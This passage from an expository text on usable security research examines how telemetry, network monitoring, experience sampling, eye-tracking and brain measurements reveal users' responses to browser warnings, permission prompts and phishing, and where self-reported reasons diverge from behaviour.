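| Wording | Design | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 69.1% |
| New | Old | 67.9% |
| New | New, with a grey background | 41.7% |
| New | New, with a yellow background | 46.7% |

The new wording made almost no difference by itself, while the new design lowered the click-through rate by 26 points. Nobody tested the old wording in the new design, so the new wording might have helped once the layout had changed. When Google released the version with the grey background to everyone, the rate fell from 63 to 38 percent. It was still 39 percent several months later, so people were probably not just reacting to something new.

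Separate surveys tested whether people understood the warnings. One question asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email, and offered two answers: their computer might get malware, or a hacker might read their email. With Chrome's old wording, 37.7 percent correctly chose the hacker. With the new wording, 49.2 percent did, no better than if they had guessed at random.

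So the new wording slightly improved people's understanding but didn't change what they did. The new design did change their behaviour, with no sign that they understood more. If a researcher asked someone who turned back at the new warning why she had done so, she might well say that attackers could steal her passwords, because the warning mentioned that. But hardly anyone who saw the same words in the old design had turned back. Without the experiment, the researcher might have rewritten the text and kept the old buttons.

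A lower click-through rate doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Felt and colleagues didn't know which warnings were caused by real attacks, so they couldn't tell whether people had become better at avoiding attacks or had just turned back more often. Some users may have missed the "Advanced" link and thought they couldn't continue. Others may have opened the page in a different browser, which Chrome would have recorded as heeding the warning. The team couldn't measure this directly. They could only look for complaints in Chrome's help centre, and found none about a missing link.

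### Watching home computers

Telemetry covers millions of people but usually contains very little about each of them. The Security Behavior Observatory, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, collected much more detail about a few hundred Windows users. With their consent, software on their home computers recorded the websites they visited, the programs they installed, their updates and their settings. Later versions also recorded scrambled passwords.

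Such records can show what the same person does over months or years without relying on her memory. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020), in *What breach?*, used them to find out who reads about security incidents. They searched the browsing histories of 303 people for pages about six major incidents. These people had been in the project for an average of 505 days, and only 16 percent had visited such a page. One of the incidents was the 2017 theft of data from the credit-rating company Equifax. Of 59 people who probably had an Equifax credit report, 15 had read about the theft.

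The software didn't record news that these people may have heard on television or read on their phones. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers surveyed 109 participants about the devices they used, and calculated that the records contained about 57 percent of their browsing. Using self-report to check the records is sensible, but the estimate can be only as accurate as the participants' answers.

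Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication: Challenges in Using Data Logs to Validate Phishing Detection Ability Metrics*, tried to use the same project's logs to check a test of how well people distinguish phishing from legitimate messages. The project's participants scored similarly to an earlier sample, and their scores correlated with their answers to SeBIS, the security questionnaire. But the scores were unrelated to whether malware, malicious files or malicious web addresses turned up on their computers.

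It is tempting to conclude that the test is worthless and that the log has exposed it. But a test can measure a real skill that has little effect on how often computers become infected. Here is an invented example:

1. In a year, 20 percent of people who are bad at spotting phishing get malware on their computers.
2. One case in ten starts with a phishing email, so phishing accounts for 2 of the 20 points.
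3. People who are good at spotting phishing fall for half as many of these emails. That saves them 1 point, so 19 percent of them get malware.

Researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 20 and 19 percent. With a panel of a few hundred, they would almost certainly find nothing, even if the test measured the skill perfectly. So this result should lower confidence that the test predicts infections, but only slightly lower confidence that it measures the ability to spot phishing.

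### Watching a whole network

Researchers can study more computers by monitoring a network instead of individual machines. *Measuring Security Practices* describes six months of monitoring 15,291 laptops and desktops on a university's residential network in 2018. Many programs contact their makers to check for updates, and the researchers learned to recognise 68 applications and operating systems from this traffic. An alert system on the network also flagged computers that behaved as if an attacker had compromised them.

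The researchers could therefore compare security habits with real harm. They found several risky behaviours that were more common on compromised computers, but few recommended practices that were clearly more common on safe ones. These are correlations, so they don't show that changing a habit would change the risk.

The records also track machines rather than people, and a student may lend her laptop to a friend or own two computers with quite different software. Some machines were hard to identify. For example, 340 had downloaded updates for both Windows and Mac, apparently because some computers were sharing their connections with other devices, and the researchers classed them all as Windows.

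The software on a machine also does not always reflect its owner's decisions. The university nominally required students to have antivirus software before they connected, so those who had it may only have been following the rule. The update records that Redmiles and colleagues compared with survey answers have a similar problem, because someone else in the household may have clicked "Install".

### Who agreed to be watched

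People who let researchers record their behaviour may differ from those who don't. Only about 1 percent of Firefox users were sharing telemetry in 2013. Akhawe and Felt suspected that these volunteers cared less about privacy and clicked through more dialogs than average. If so, the true clickthrough rates would be even lower. Volunteers who install monitoring software may also take more care because they know someone is watching, though such care is harder to keep up for 505 days than for an hour in a laboratory.

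Telling people exactly what a study is about could put them on their guard, so researchers sometimes give participants a misleading account of the study or simulate an attack without telling them. In 2021, Distler and colleagues reviewed 284 papers on usable security and privacy and found that few used deception. Researchers who use it normally tell participants the truth soon afterwards, so that they don't keep worrying about, for example, a stolen password.

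It isn't clear how often researchers need to mislead participants. In two experiments that Distler and colleagues describe, telling participants to pay attention to security had no detectable effect on ordinary users or students. In a third, it clearly made student programmers more likely to attempt a secure solution.

Some field experiments don't ask for consent. Distler and colleagues mention a 2007 study by Jagatic and colleagues, whose ethics board waived the requirement. People still resented being included without being asked. Simulated attacks in everyday life are also risky, because people who get used to fake attacks may ignore a real one. Watching a real attack without stepping in is hard to defend too.

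Live tests of warnings are milder, but they can still do harm if a new design is worse than the old one. Felt and colleagues tested only designs they expected to help, watched the results as they came in, and were ready to stop the test. After the 2014 experiment, they declined to try the less effective versions on Chrome's general users because they now believed those versions would lead to more successful attacks. That was surely right, but it means they have no direct evidence of how general users would have reacted to those versions.

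Protecting privacy also limits what researchers can learn. In the campus study, the researchers discarded the content of each connection, encrypted the addresses that could identify a computer, and made it a rule never to work out whose computer it was. They therefore could not ask a student whose computer was behaving oddly what she believed she was doing.

### Asking within seconds

One compromise, called experience sampling, is to ask people a few questions the moment something happens. The browser records what they did, and they give their reasons before they have had much time to forget them.

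In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had just heeded or ignored a real warning. Users gave many different reasons, which depended on the situation. The researchers found no single dominant problem, such as habituation, and concluded that designers would have to clear up a range of smaller misunderstandings.

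These answers are good evidence that people think about different things when they see a warning. They are weaker evidence against habituation, because a person who clicks out of habit may not know it. The 2013 timing data, in which people dismissed the most common error fastest, may be better evidence of habit than the answers are.

*Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) combined records and questions on a larger scale. Websites often ask to send notifications or to use a visitor's location, microphone or camera. In Chrome on desktop, the user can allow, deny or ignore the request, or dismiss it by clicking an "x". Harbach collected records of these choices from more than 100 million copies of Chrome over 28 days in 2023. Across the four permissions, people ignored 42.7 percent of requests, dismissed 33.9 percent, allowed 14.6 percent and denied 8.8 percent.

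In the months before, Chrome had shown some users a short questionnaire roughly five seconds after a request disappeared. In one version, 16,507 people chose their reasons from a list. Harbach classed a reason as rational if it was about the website's features, trust in its developer or wanting to decide later.

| What the person had done | Gave at least one rational reason | Couldn't remember what they did |
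|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 73.1% | 8.2% |
| Denied | 80.1% | 12.2% |
| Dismissed | 67.1% | 22.0% |
| Ignored | 51.4% | 18.8% |

Chrome's records don't distinguish people who missed a request from those who saw it and decided to leave it alone. In the survey, 30.4 percent of people who had ignored a request said they hadn't noticed it. Designers who want people to notice requests need to know this share.

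The answers also show that people can forget a small decision quickly. About a fifth of those who had dismissed or ignored a request said, within a minute or so, that they couldn't remember what they had done. Ericsson and Simon would expect this of a choice that took only a moment's attention.

A sensible reason for a decision isn't necessarily the real one, even if the person gives it promptly. "I don't trust this website" is a sensible reason to deny a request, so it is also an easy explanation to come up with afterwards.

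The other big weakness is that only 1.1 percent of the 1.9 million invitations led to an answer. The response rate was 3.8 percent for people who had just allowed a website to use their microphone and 0.4 percent for those who had ignored a request to send notifications. Harbach worries that people who find pop-ups annoying were the least likely to answer a questionnaire in a pop-up. Chrome invited each person at most once every 180 days, which limits the annoyance but prevents the survey from showing how one person's reasons change from one request to the next.

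The records show that people allowed 27.4 percent of location requests made within five seconds of a click or key press on the page, compared with 9.0 percent of other location requests. Yet in their answers, people who had just clicked or typed were no more likely to give a rational reason for their decision, and only slightly more likely to feel sure why the website was asking.

Perhaps the timing of the request influenced people in a way their answers didn't reflect. Or perhaps the websites that ask only after a click, such as maps with a "find me" button, are the ones where people want to share their location anyway. Harbach's data can't separate these explanations, because the websites' developers chose when to ask. Developers could test this by varying the timing at random and asking people for their reasons right after they decide.

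## What eye-tracking and physiological measures add

An eye-tracker can often show whether a person overlooked a permission request or saw it and left it alone, which Chrome's records couldn't show. It shines a light on the eye, films it, and calculates from the image which point on the screen the person is looking at.

Hogan, Barry and Torres (2015) explain in *Keeping an eye on how users perceive optionality in purchasing decisions* that the eye pauses on one spot for between a tenth and half a second (a fixation), then jumps to the next in a tenth of a second or less (a saccade). The jumps are too quick for people to notice, so a questionnaire is unlikely to capture them. Researchers usually mark out areas of the screen, such as a button or a web address, then count the fixations in each area, add up their durations, and note the order in which the person visited the areas.

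The order in which people look at things can reveal habits that nobody would think to mention. In *When Eye-tracking Meets Cognitive Modeling*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017) recorded the eye movements of nine people using an experimental login system. Users had to find a secret picture among several others, then follow a hidden instruction to work out which button to press. In 59 percent of cases, they glanced back at the picture before moving on to the buttons. The researchers had already built two models of how people would do the task, and neither included this glance. The rate varied with the instruction, from 41 percent for "up" to 92 percent for "down". This may help explain why some instructions take longer to answer, a difference that an attacker watching the login could exploit.

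### From looking to deciding

Suppose an eye-tracker had been running when Owen clicked through the certificate warning, and it recorded his gaze on the web address. A researcher who concludes that he clicked because he recognised the address is relying on four claims:

1. Owen looked at the address.
2. He noticed what it said, and wasn't just resting his eyes there while thinking about the invoice.
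3. He understood it, which includes knowing which part of a long address identifies the site's owner.
4. He used it, so a different address would have changed his decision.

The recording supports the first claim and makes the second more likely. The researcher would have to ask Owen about the address to check whether he understood it. To find out whether people use it, she would have to vary the address at random and see whether their decisions change.

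A recording that shows no look at the address is more informative. People can hardly read small text without looking at it, so if Owen's gaze never came near the address, he almost certainly didn't read it there. (He could still have noticed something large, such as a red background, from the corner of his eye.)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the tracker records a look at the address for 95 percent of people who use it and for 50 percent of people who don't, because their eyes wander. The likelihood ratio in favour of a person having used the address is then 95/50, or 1.9, if a look is recorded and 5/50, or 0.1, if none is. A researcher who initially thought Owen was equally likely to have used the address or not should put the probability that he used it at 66 percent if the tracker recorded a look and 9 percent if it didn't.

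If a badly adjusted tracker records a look for only 80 percent of the people who use the address, the likelihood ratio for a recorded look falls only slightly, from 1.9 to 1.6. But the ratio for no recorded look rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the probability that a person with no recorded look used the address rises from 9 to 29 percent. Measurement error therefore most weakens the inference that gaze data support best, which is that people who did not look at the address did not use it.

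### Padlocks that people say they check

Browsers have long used small signs, such as a padlock or the letters "https", to show that a connection is encrypted. In *Comparative Eye Tracking of Experts and Novices in Web Single Sign-on*, Arianezhad, Camp and colleagues (2012) compared how much people said they used these signs with how much they looked at them. The 19 participants used a Facebook account to log in to other websites, an arrangement called single sign-on. They also commented on two blogs using an account the researchers had set up with a different login service. The researchers told them the study was about social media. The eye-tracker failed for one participant.

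Afterwards, a survey asked participants how they decide whether it is safe to enter a password on a website. Answering in their own words, only four mentioned the padlock, "https" or the site's certificate. All four had security expertise, and two of them had looked at the signs. Several screens later, the survey listed the signs and asked which ones participants looked for, and 16 of the 19 ticked at least one of the three. The number they ticked correlated only weakly (0.19) with how long they had looked at the signs during their first Facebook login.

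The correlation is weak evidence that people invent their security checks. With 18 people, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about -0.3 to 0.6. The survey also asked what people generally do, while the recording covered one login. Someone who knows where the padlock is may need only a glance, so a short look isn't necessarily careless. The jump from 4 people to 16 is more worrying for survey researchers, because it suggests that many people recognised a sensible answer on the list that they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

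Arianezhad and colleagues also describe a 2005 study by Whalen and Inkpen in which participants' reports were mostly accurate. Seven of the 16 participants said they had looked for "https", and the eye-tracking data confirmed all seven. Twelve said they had looked for a padlock or key, and the data confirmed 11. But nobody had looked at any of these signs until the researchers told them to think about security. People seem able to report a check they made deliberately, but that doesn't show that they make the same check when reading their email.

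The single sign-on study also shows how hard it is to tell whether someone looked at a padlock. After the standard adjustment, the tracker was wrong by an average of 40 to 50 pixels, even for people without astigmatism, and some of the signs were less than 50 pixels apart. For some participants, the error was worst near the edges of the screen, where browsers put the signs. The researchers therefore asked everyone to look at the spots where the signs would appear, and used those readings to decide what counted as a look.

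The researchers' own login service didn't use encryption, so its pages had no padlock. Even so, on one of them, novices spent an average of 0.14 seconds looking where the signs would have been, and people with computer expertise but no security expertise spent 0.46 seconds. They may have been checking for a missing padlock, reading the address or looking at something nearby. Participants clearly looked at the signs more than usual on only two occasions, when they first logged in with Facebook and when Amazon asked for their personal information. Otherwise, the researchers found no credible difference in the number of looks between the Facebook tasks and the tasks without encryption.

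### Making people look

If people accept dangerous permissions because they don't look at them, making them look should lead to more refusals. *Look Before You Authorize* (Javed and Shehab, 2017) tested this with a browser extension that disabled the "Allow" and "Deny" buttons on Facebook's permission requests until the user had looked at the text for about three seconds.

Researchers asked 60 people to try what they described as an eye-controlled browser. Each person went through the requests from three apps. The last app asked for their Social Security number, which no real app does. Twenty people saw ordinary requests, 20 had to wait three seconds before the buttons worked, and 20 had to look at the text.

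| | Ordinary request | Three-second wait | Had to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gaze readings on the text (ten per second) | 14 | 33 | 38 |
| Share of permissions correctly identified afterwards | 30% | 27% | 67% |
| Refused the request for a Social Security number | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

On average, people who had to wait spent more than twice as long looking at the text as those who saw ordinary requests, but they identified no more of the permissions. A researcher with only the gaze data might have concluded that the delay had made people read. Viewing times in this group varied enormously, so a few people who stared at the text may have raised the average. People who had to look at the text did identify more permissions, perhaps because the instructions told them which text to look at.

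The effect on decisions is uncertain. The difference in refusals did not meet the strict threshold that Javed and Shehab set because they were testing several outcomes. With only 20 people in the group, 3 refusals are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent.

In a second experiment, 45 other people answered 20 harmless requests followed by 10 that included the Social Security number. Those who had to look identified 90 percent of the permissions, compared with 60 percent for those who saw ordinary requests and 53 percent for those who had to wait. Those who had to look refused 32 percent of the dangerous requests, compared with 20 percent for those who saw ordinary requests and 29 percent for those who had to wait, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

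When Javed and Shehab revealed the purpose of the first experiment, most participants said they had noticed the strange request but accepted it because they were in a laboratory. If that is true, they accepted the permission despite noticing and understanding it, because they had a stronger reason to accept. But, as in the laboratory studies of browser warnings, blaming the setting may be an excuse.

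### Small pupils and tired readers

*Eye Tracking Study to Analyze Context Encoding During Phishing Decision Making* (Xu and Rajivan, 2026) examined whether mental workload makes people more vulnerable to phishing. In the study, 48 students each handled 50 emails on behalf of an invented person whose job, family and interests they could look up. The researchers told them the study was about managing email and didn't mention phishing. Before handling the emails, some students solved 2 counting puzzles and others solved 20.

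The researchers measured how well students spotted phishing with a statistic called d-prime, which separates skill from general suspicion:

d′ = z(share of phishing emails caught) − z(share of genuine emails wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A student who catches 60 percent of phishing emails and wrongly flags 20 percent of genuine ones scores 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. A student who catches 80 percent but wrongly flags 40 percent gets the same score. The second student is more suspicious but no better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones.

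Students who solved 20 puzzles reported a heavier workload, but this had no significant effect on their d-prime, their general suspicion or the number of fixations they made. The students were more likely to respond to an email when they had made more saccades, when their first fixation had lasted longer and when their pupils were smaller.

These results cover all kinds of email, so they don't show who falls for phishing. They also don't show that eye movements affect decisions, since someone who has already decided to reply will probably read more of the email and so make more saccades.

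Xu and Rajivan interpret the small pupils as a sign of fatigue and conclude that tired people were more likely to respond, and therefore to fall for phishing. But pupils also shrink in bright light and widen with mental effort, so a student's pupils might be small because an email was easy to deal with. The puzzles, which were meant to tire people, didn't make them significantly more susceptible to phishing.

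A common mistake with bodily signals is to assume that if tired people usually have small pupils, then people with small pupils are usually tired. Suppose that 80 percent of tired readers and 60 percent of alert ones have small pupils, and that one reader in five is tired. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, so small pupils raise the probability that a reader is tired only from 20 to 25 percent. Similarly, in the choice blindness experiments, wide pupils after a swap could indicate either surprise or effort.

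### A brain wave against a questionnaire

Some researchers hope that brain measurements will reveal attitudes to risk that people can't or won't report. *Using Measures of Risk Perception to Predict Information Security Behavior* (Vance, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared brain measurements with survey answers from 62 students. The students answered questions about risk in general and about malware at least a week before the experiment.

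In the laboratory, the students played a card game for imaginary money while wearing caps with 128 sensors that recorded electrical activity in the brain. The researchers measured the P300, a wave that peaks between a quarter and half a second after someone sees something they need to tell apart from other things. For each student, the researchers subtracted the average P300 after small, frequent losses from the average after rare, large losses.

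The students then went to another room and used their own laptops to sort online pictures of Batman into real and animated ones, with ten seconds for each. Security warnings occasionally appeared, and heeding one counted as a wrong answer, which put a small amount of extra course credit at risk. Halfway through, a message from a supposed Algerian hacker filled the screen and began a ten-second countdown. At least seven students stopped the experiment, for example by shutting the laptop or pulling out the network cable.

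The students ignored 73 percent of the warnings before this scare and 66 percent after it. The table shows how well each measure predicted how many warnings they ignored. Zero means no link, and a negative number means students who scored higher ignored fewer warnings. The questionnaire scores for the period after the scare come from a second survey at the end of the session.

| | Before the scare | After the scare |
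|---|---|---|
| P300 difference | -0.28 | -0.32 |
| Perceived risk from malware | -0.08 | -0.25 |
| Perceived chance of getting malware | -0.03 | -0.29 |
| Perceived severity of malware | 0.08 | -0.06 |

None of the questionnaire measures, including two of general attitudes to risk, significantly predicted behaviour before the scare. Vance and colleagues conclude that the P300 was a strong predictor and the questionnaire a poor one, but the P300 accounted for less than 8 percent of the variation in how many warnings students ignored before the scare. They didn't test directly whether it was better than the questionnaire in that period, and with 62 people, the gap between -0.28 and -0.08 could be due to chance. When they compared them for the period after the scare, the P300 was not significantly better than either perceived risk or the perceived chance of getting malware.

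The researchers think the questionnaire predicted behavior better after the scare because the students had become aware of the danger. Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception suggests another explanation. The students completed the second survey just after the task, so someone who had ignored a lot of warnings might have inferred that she couldn't be very worried about malware. But students' answers about perceived risk in the first survey, completed before they saw any warnings, also predicted what they did after the scare (-0.22), which counts against this explanation. Their answers in the first survey about the chance of getting malware did not predict what they did after the scare.

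Even if the P300 perfectly predicted which students would ignore warnings, it wouldn't explain why a student ignored a particular one. The researchers recorded it during a card game, before any warnings appeared. They acknowledge that other scientists have linked it to attention, to the suppression of unrelated brain activity and to updating one's picture of a situation. A student with a small response to the large loss might not care much about losses, or might not have been paying attention. Either could lead her to ignore warnings, so a small P300 isn't evidence that she was unafraid of malware.

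### Getting used to warnings

Habituation suits these methods better, because people may not notice their own attention fading. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied habituation with a brain scanner and an eye-tracker in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), then ran a separate experiment on people's own phones.

Fifteen people spent about half an hour in the scanner on each of five consecutive days. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 40 warnings that appeared four times each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the others changed each time, for example by turning red or jiggling. The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in visual areas of the brain also weakened as the warnings repeated, an effect called repetition suppression. The same laboratory examined this effect further in *Repetition of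 Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020). Attention partly recovered overnight and declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

Someone who recognises a warning can look at it less and still heed it, as Vance and colleagues point out, so fewer fixations don't necessarily mean worse decisions. The people in the scanner only rated how serious each warning was, so they had no chance to heed or ignore it.

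In the second experiment, 102 students used an app store on their own Android phones for three weeks. Each weekday they chose three apps to install and review, and each app displayed a list of permissions first. The researchers had told them not to install any app whose list included one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and had used a quiz to check that they knew the four. Students who reviewed too many of these apps risked losing course credit. On average, the students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day.

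Students rejected 87 percent of the dangerous apps at the start and 64 percent after three weeks. The later figure was 55 percent among those whose warnings always looked the same and 76 percent among those whose warnings kept changing. Yet when the researchers asked students at the end how much the dangerous permissions concerned them, the average answer was 6 out of 7. A survey about their attitudes would not have shown that they had begun to install so many of these apps.

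Nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app, so they may have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, and that adherence held up better in the group whose warnings changed. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the changing appearance probably caused the difference. It might have kept people's attention or made each warning seem more important.

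The scanner results make habituation a more plausible explanation, but the link is indirect because the two experiments used different people and different warnings, and nobody tracked the phone users' eyes. A designer deciding whether to vary a warning's appearance could rely on the phone experiment alone.

People do sometimes give habituation as their reason. In Krol, Moroz and Sasse's experiment with the PDF warning, 56 percent of those who ignored it later said they did so because they see warnings every day. As with false alarms, they may have been repeating a common belief.

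Habituation can also affect people who have no reason to mention it. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once, and were less likely to heed it. The effect depended on how similar the two looked. Someone in this position could truthfully say that she had never seen the warning before, and it would be natural for her to look for another reason for ignoring it.

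### Replaying a person's gaze

A long look in a gaze recording could mean interest or confusion, so researchers need the participant to help interpret it. Hogan and colleagues therefore combined eye-tracking with interviews in a pilot study of six people. The participants decided what to do with the checkboxes on eight shopping pages, some of which had confusing wording, such as an instruction to untick the box to avoid getting a newsletter. They then watched a recording of the screen with their own gaze superimposed and described what they had been thinking.

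People generally looked longer at boxes with negative wording, and their comments suggested that they found this wording harder to understand. The pages also differed in length and in how much persuasive language they used, so with six participants the looking times alone would have been weak evidence.

Hogan and colleagues didn't ask people to think aloud while they decided, because talking might have changed where they looked. A replay restores some of the cues people had at the time, as Newell and Shanks recommend for any test of awareness. The pilot study cites research in which people commented more with a replay than without one, and replays uncovered more problems with a website.

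Neither finding shows that the reasons people give are more accurate. A complaint about a confusing checkbox can be useful even if the person only thought of it during the replay. But a thought that first occurred to them during the replay can't have caused the decision they are explaining.

Suppose Ines watches a replay of her eye movements in which her gaze goes straight to the blue "Later" button. She might say, "I knew I didn't have time, so I went straight for that." She may be remembering her reason or inferring it from the moving dot on the screen. The recording could be more useful to a designer than her comment, especially if her eyes never reached the grey "Install" text.

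Researchers could adapt Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with onlookers by showing the same replay to strangers and asking them to explain Ines's decision. They could also show some people another person's gaze as if it were their own, as in the photograph swap. Anyone who explained that gaze without hesitation would be making up at least part of the explanation.

Researchers could test whether replays make stated reasons more accurate by randomly swapping the styles of the two buttons, then asking people why they clicked "Later", with a replay for half of them. If the buttons' appearance affects people and the replay helps them report it, those who saw a blue "Later" button should mention its appearance more often than those who saw a grey one, and the gap should be wider with the replay. Some of them might only be inferring from the replay that the button had caught their eye, which wouldn't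 be introspection but would still help someone redesigning the prompt.
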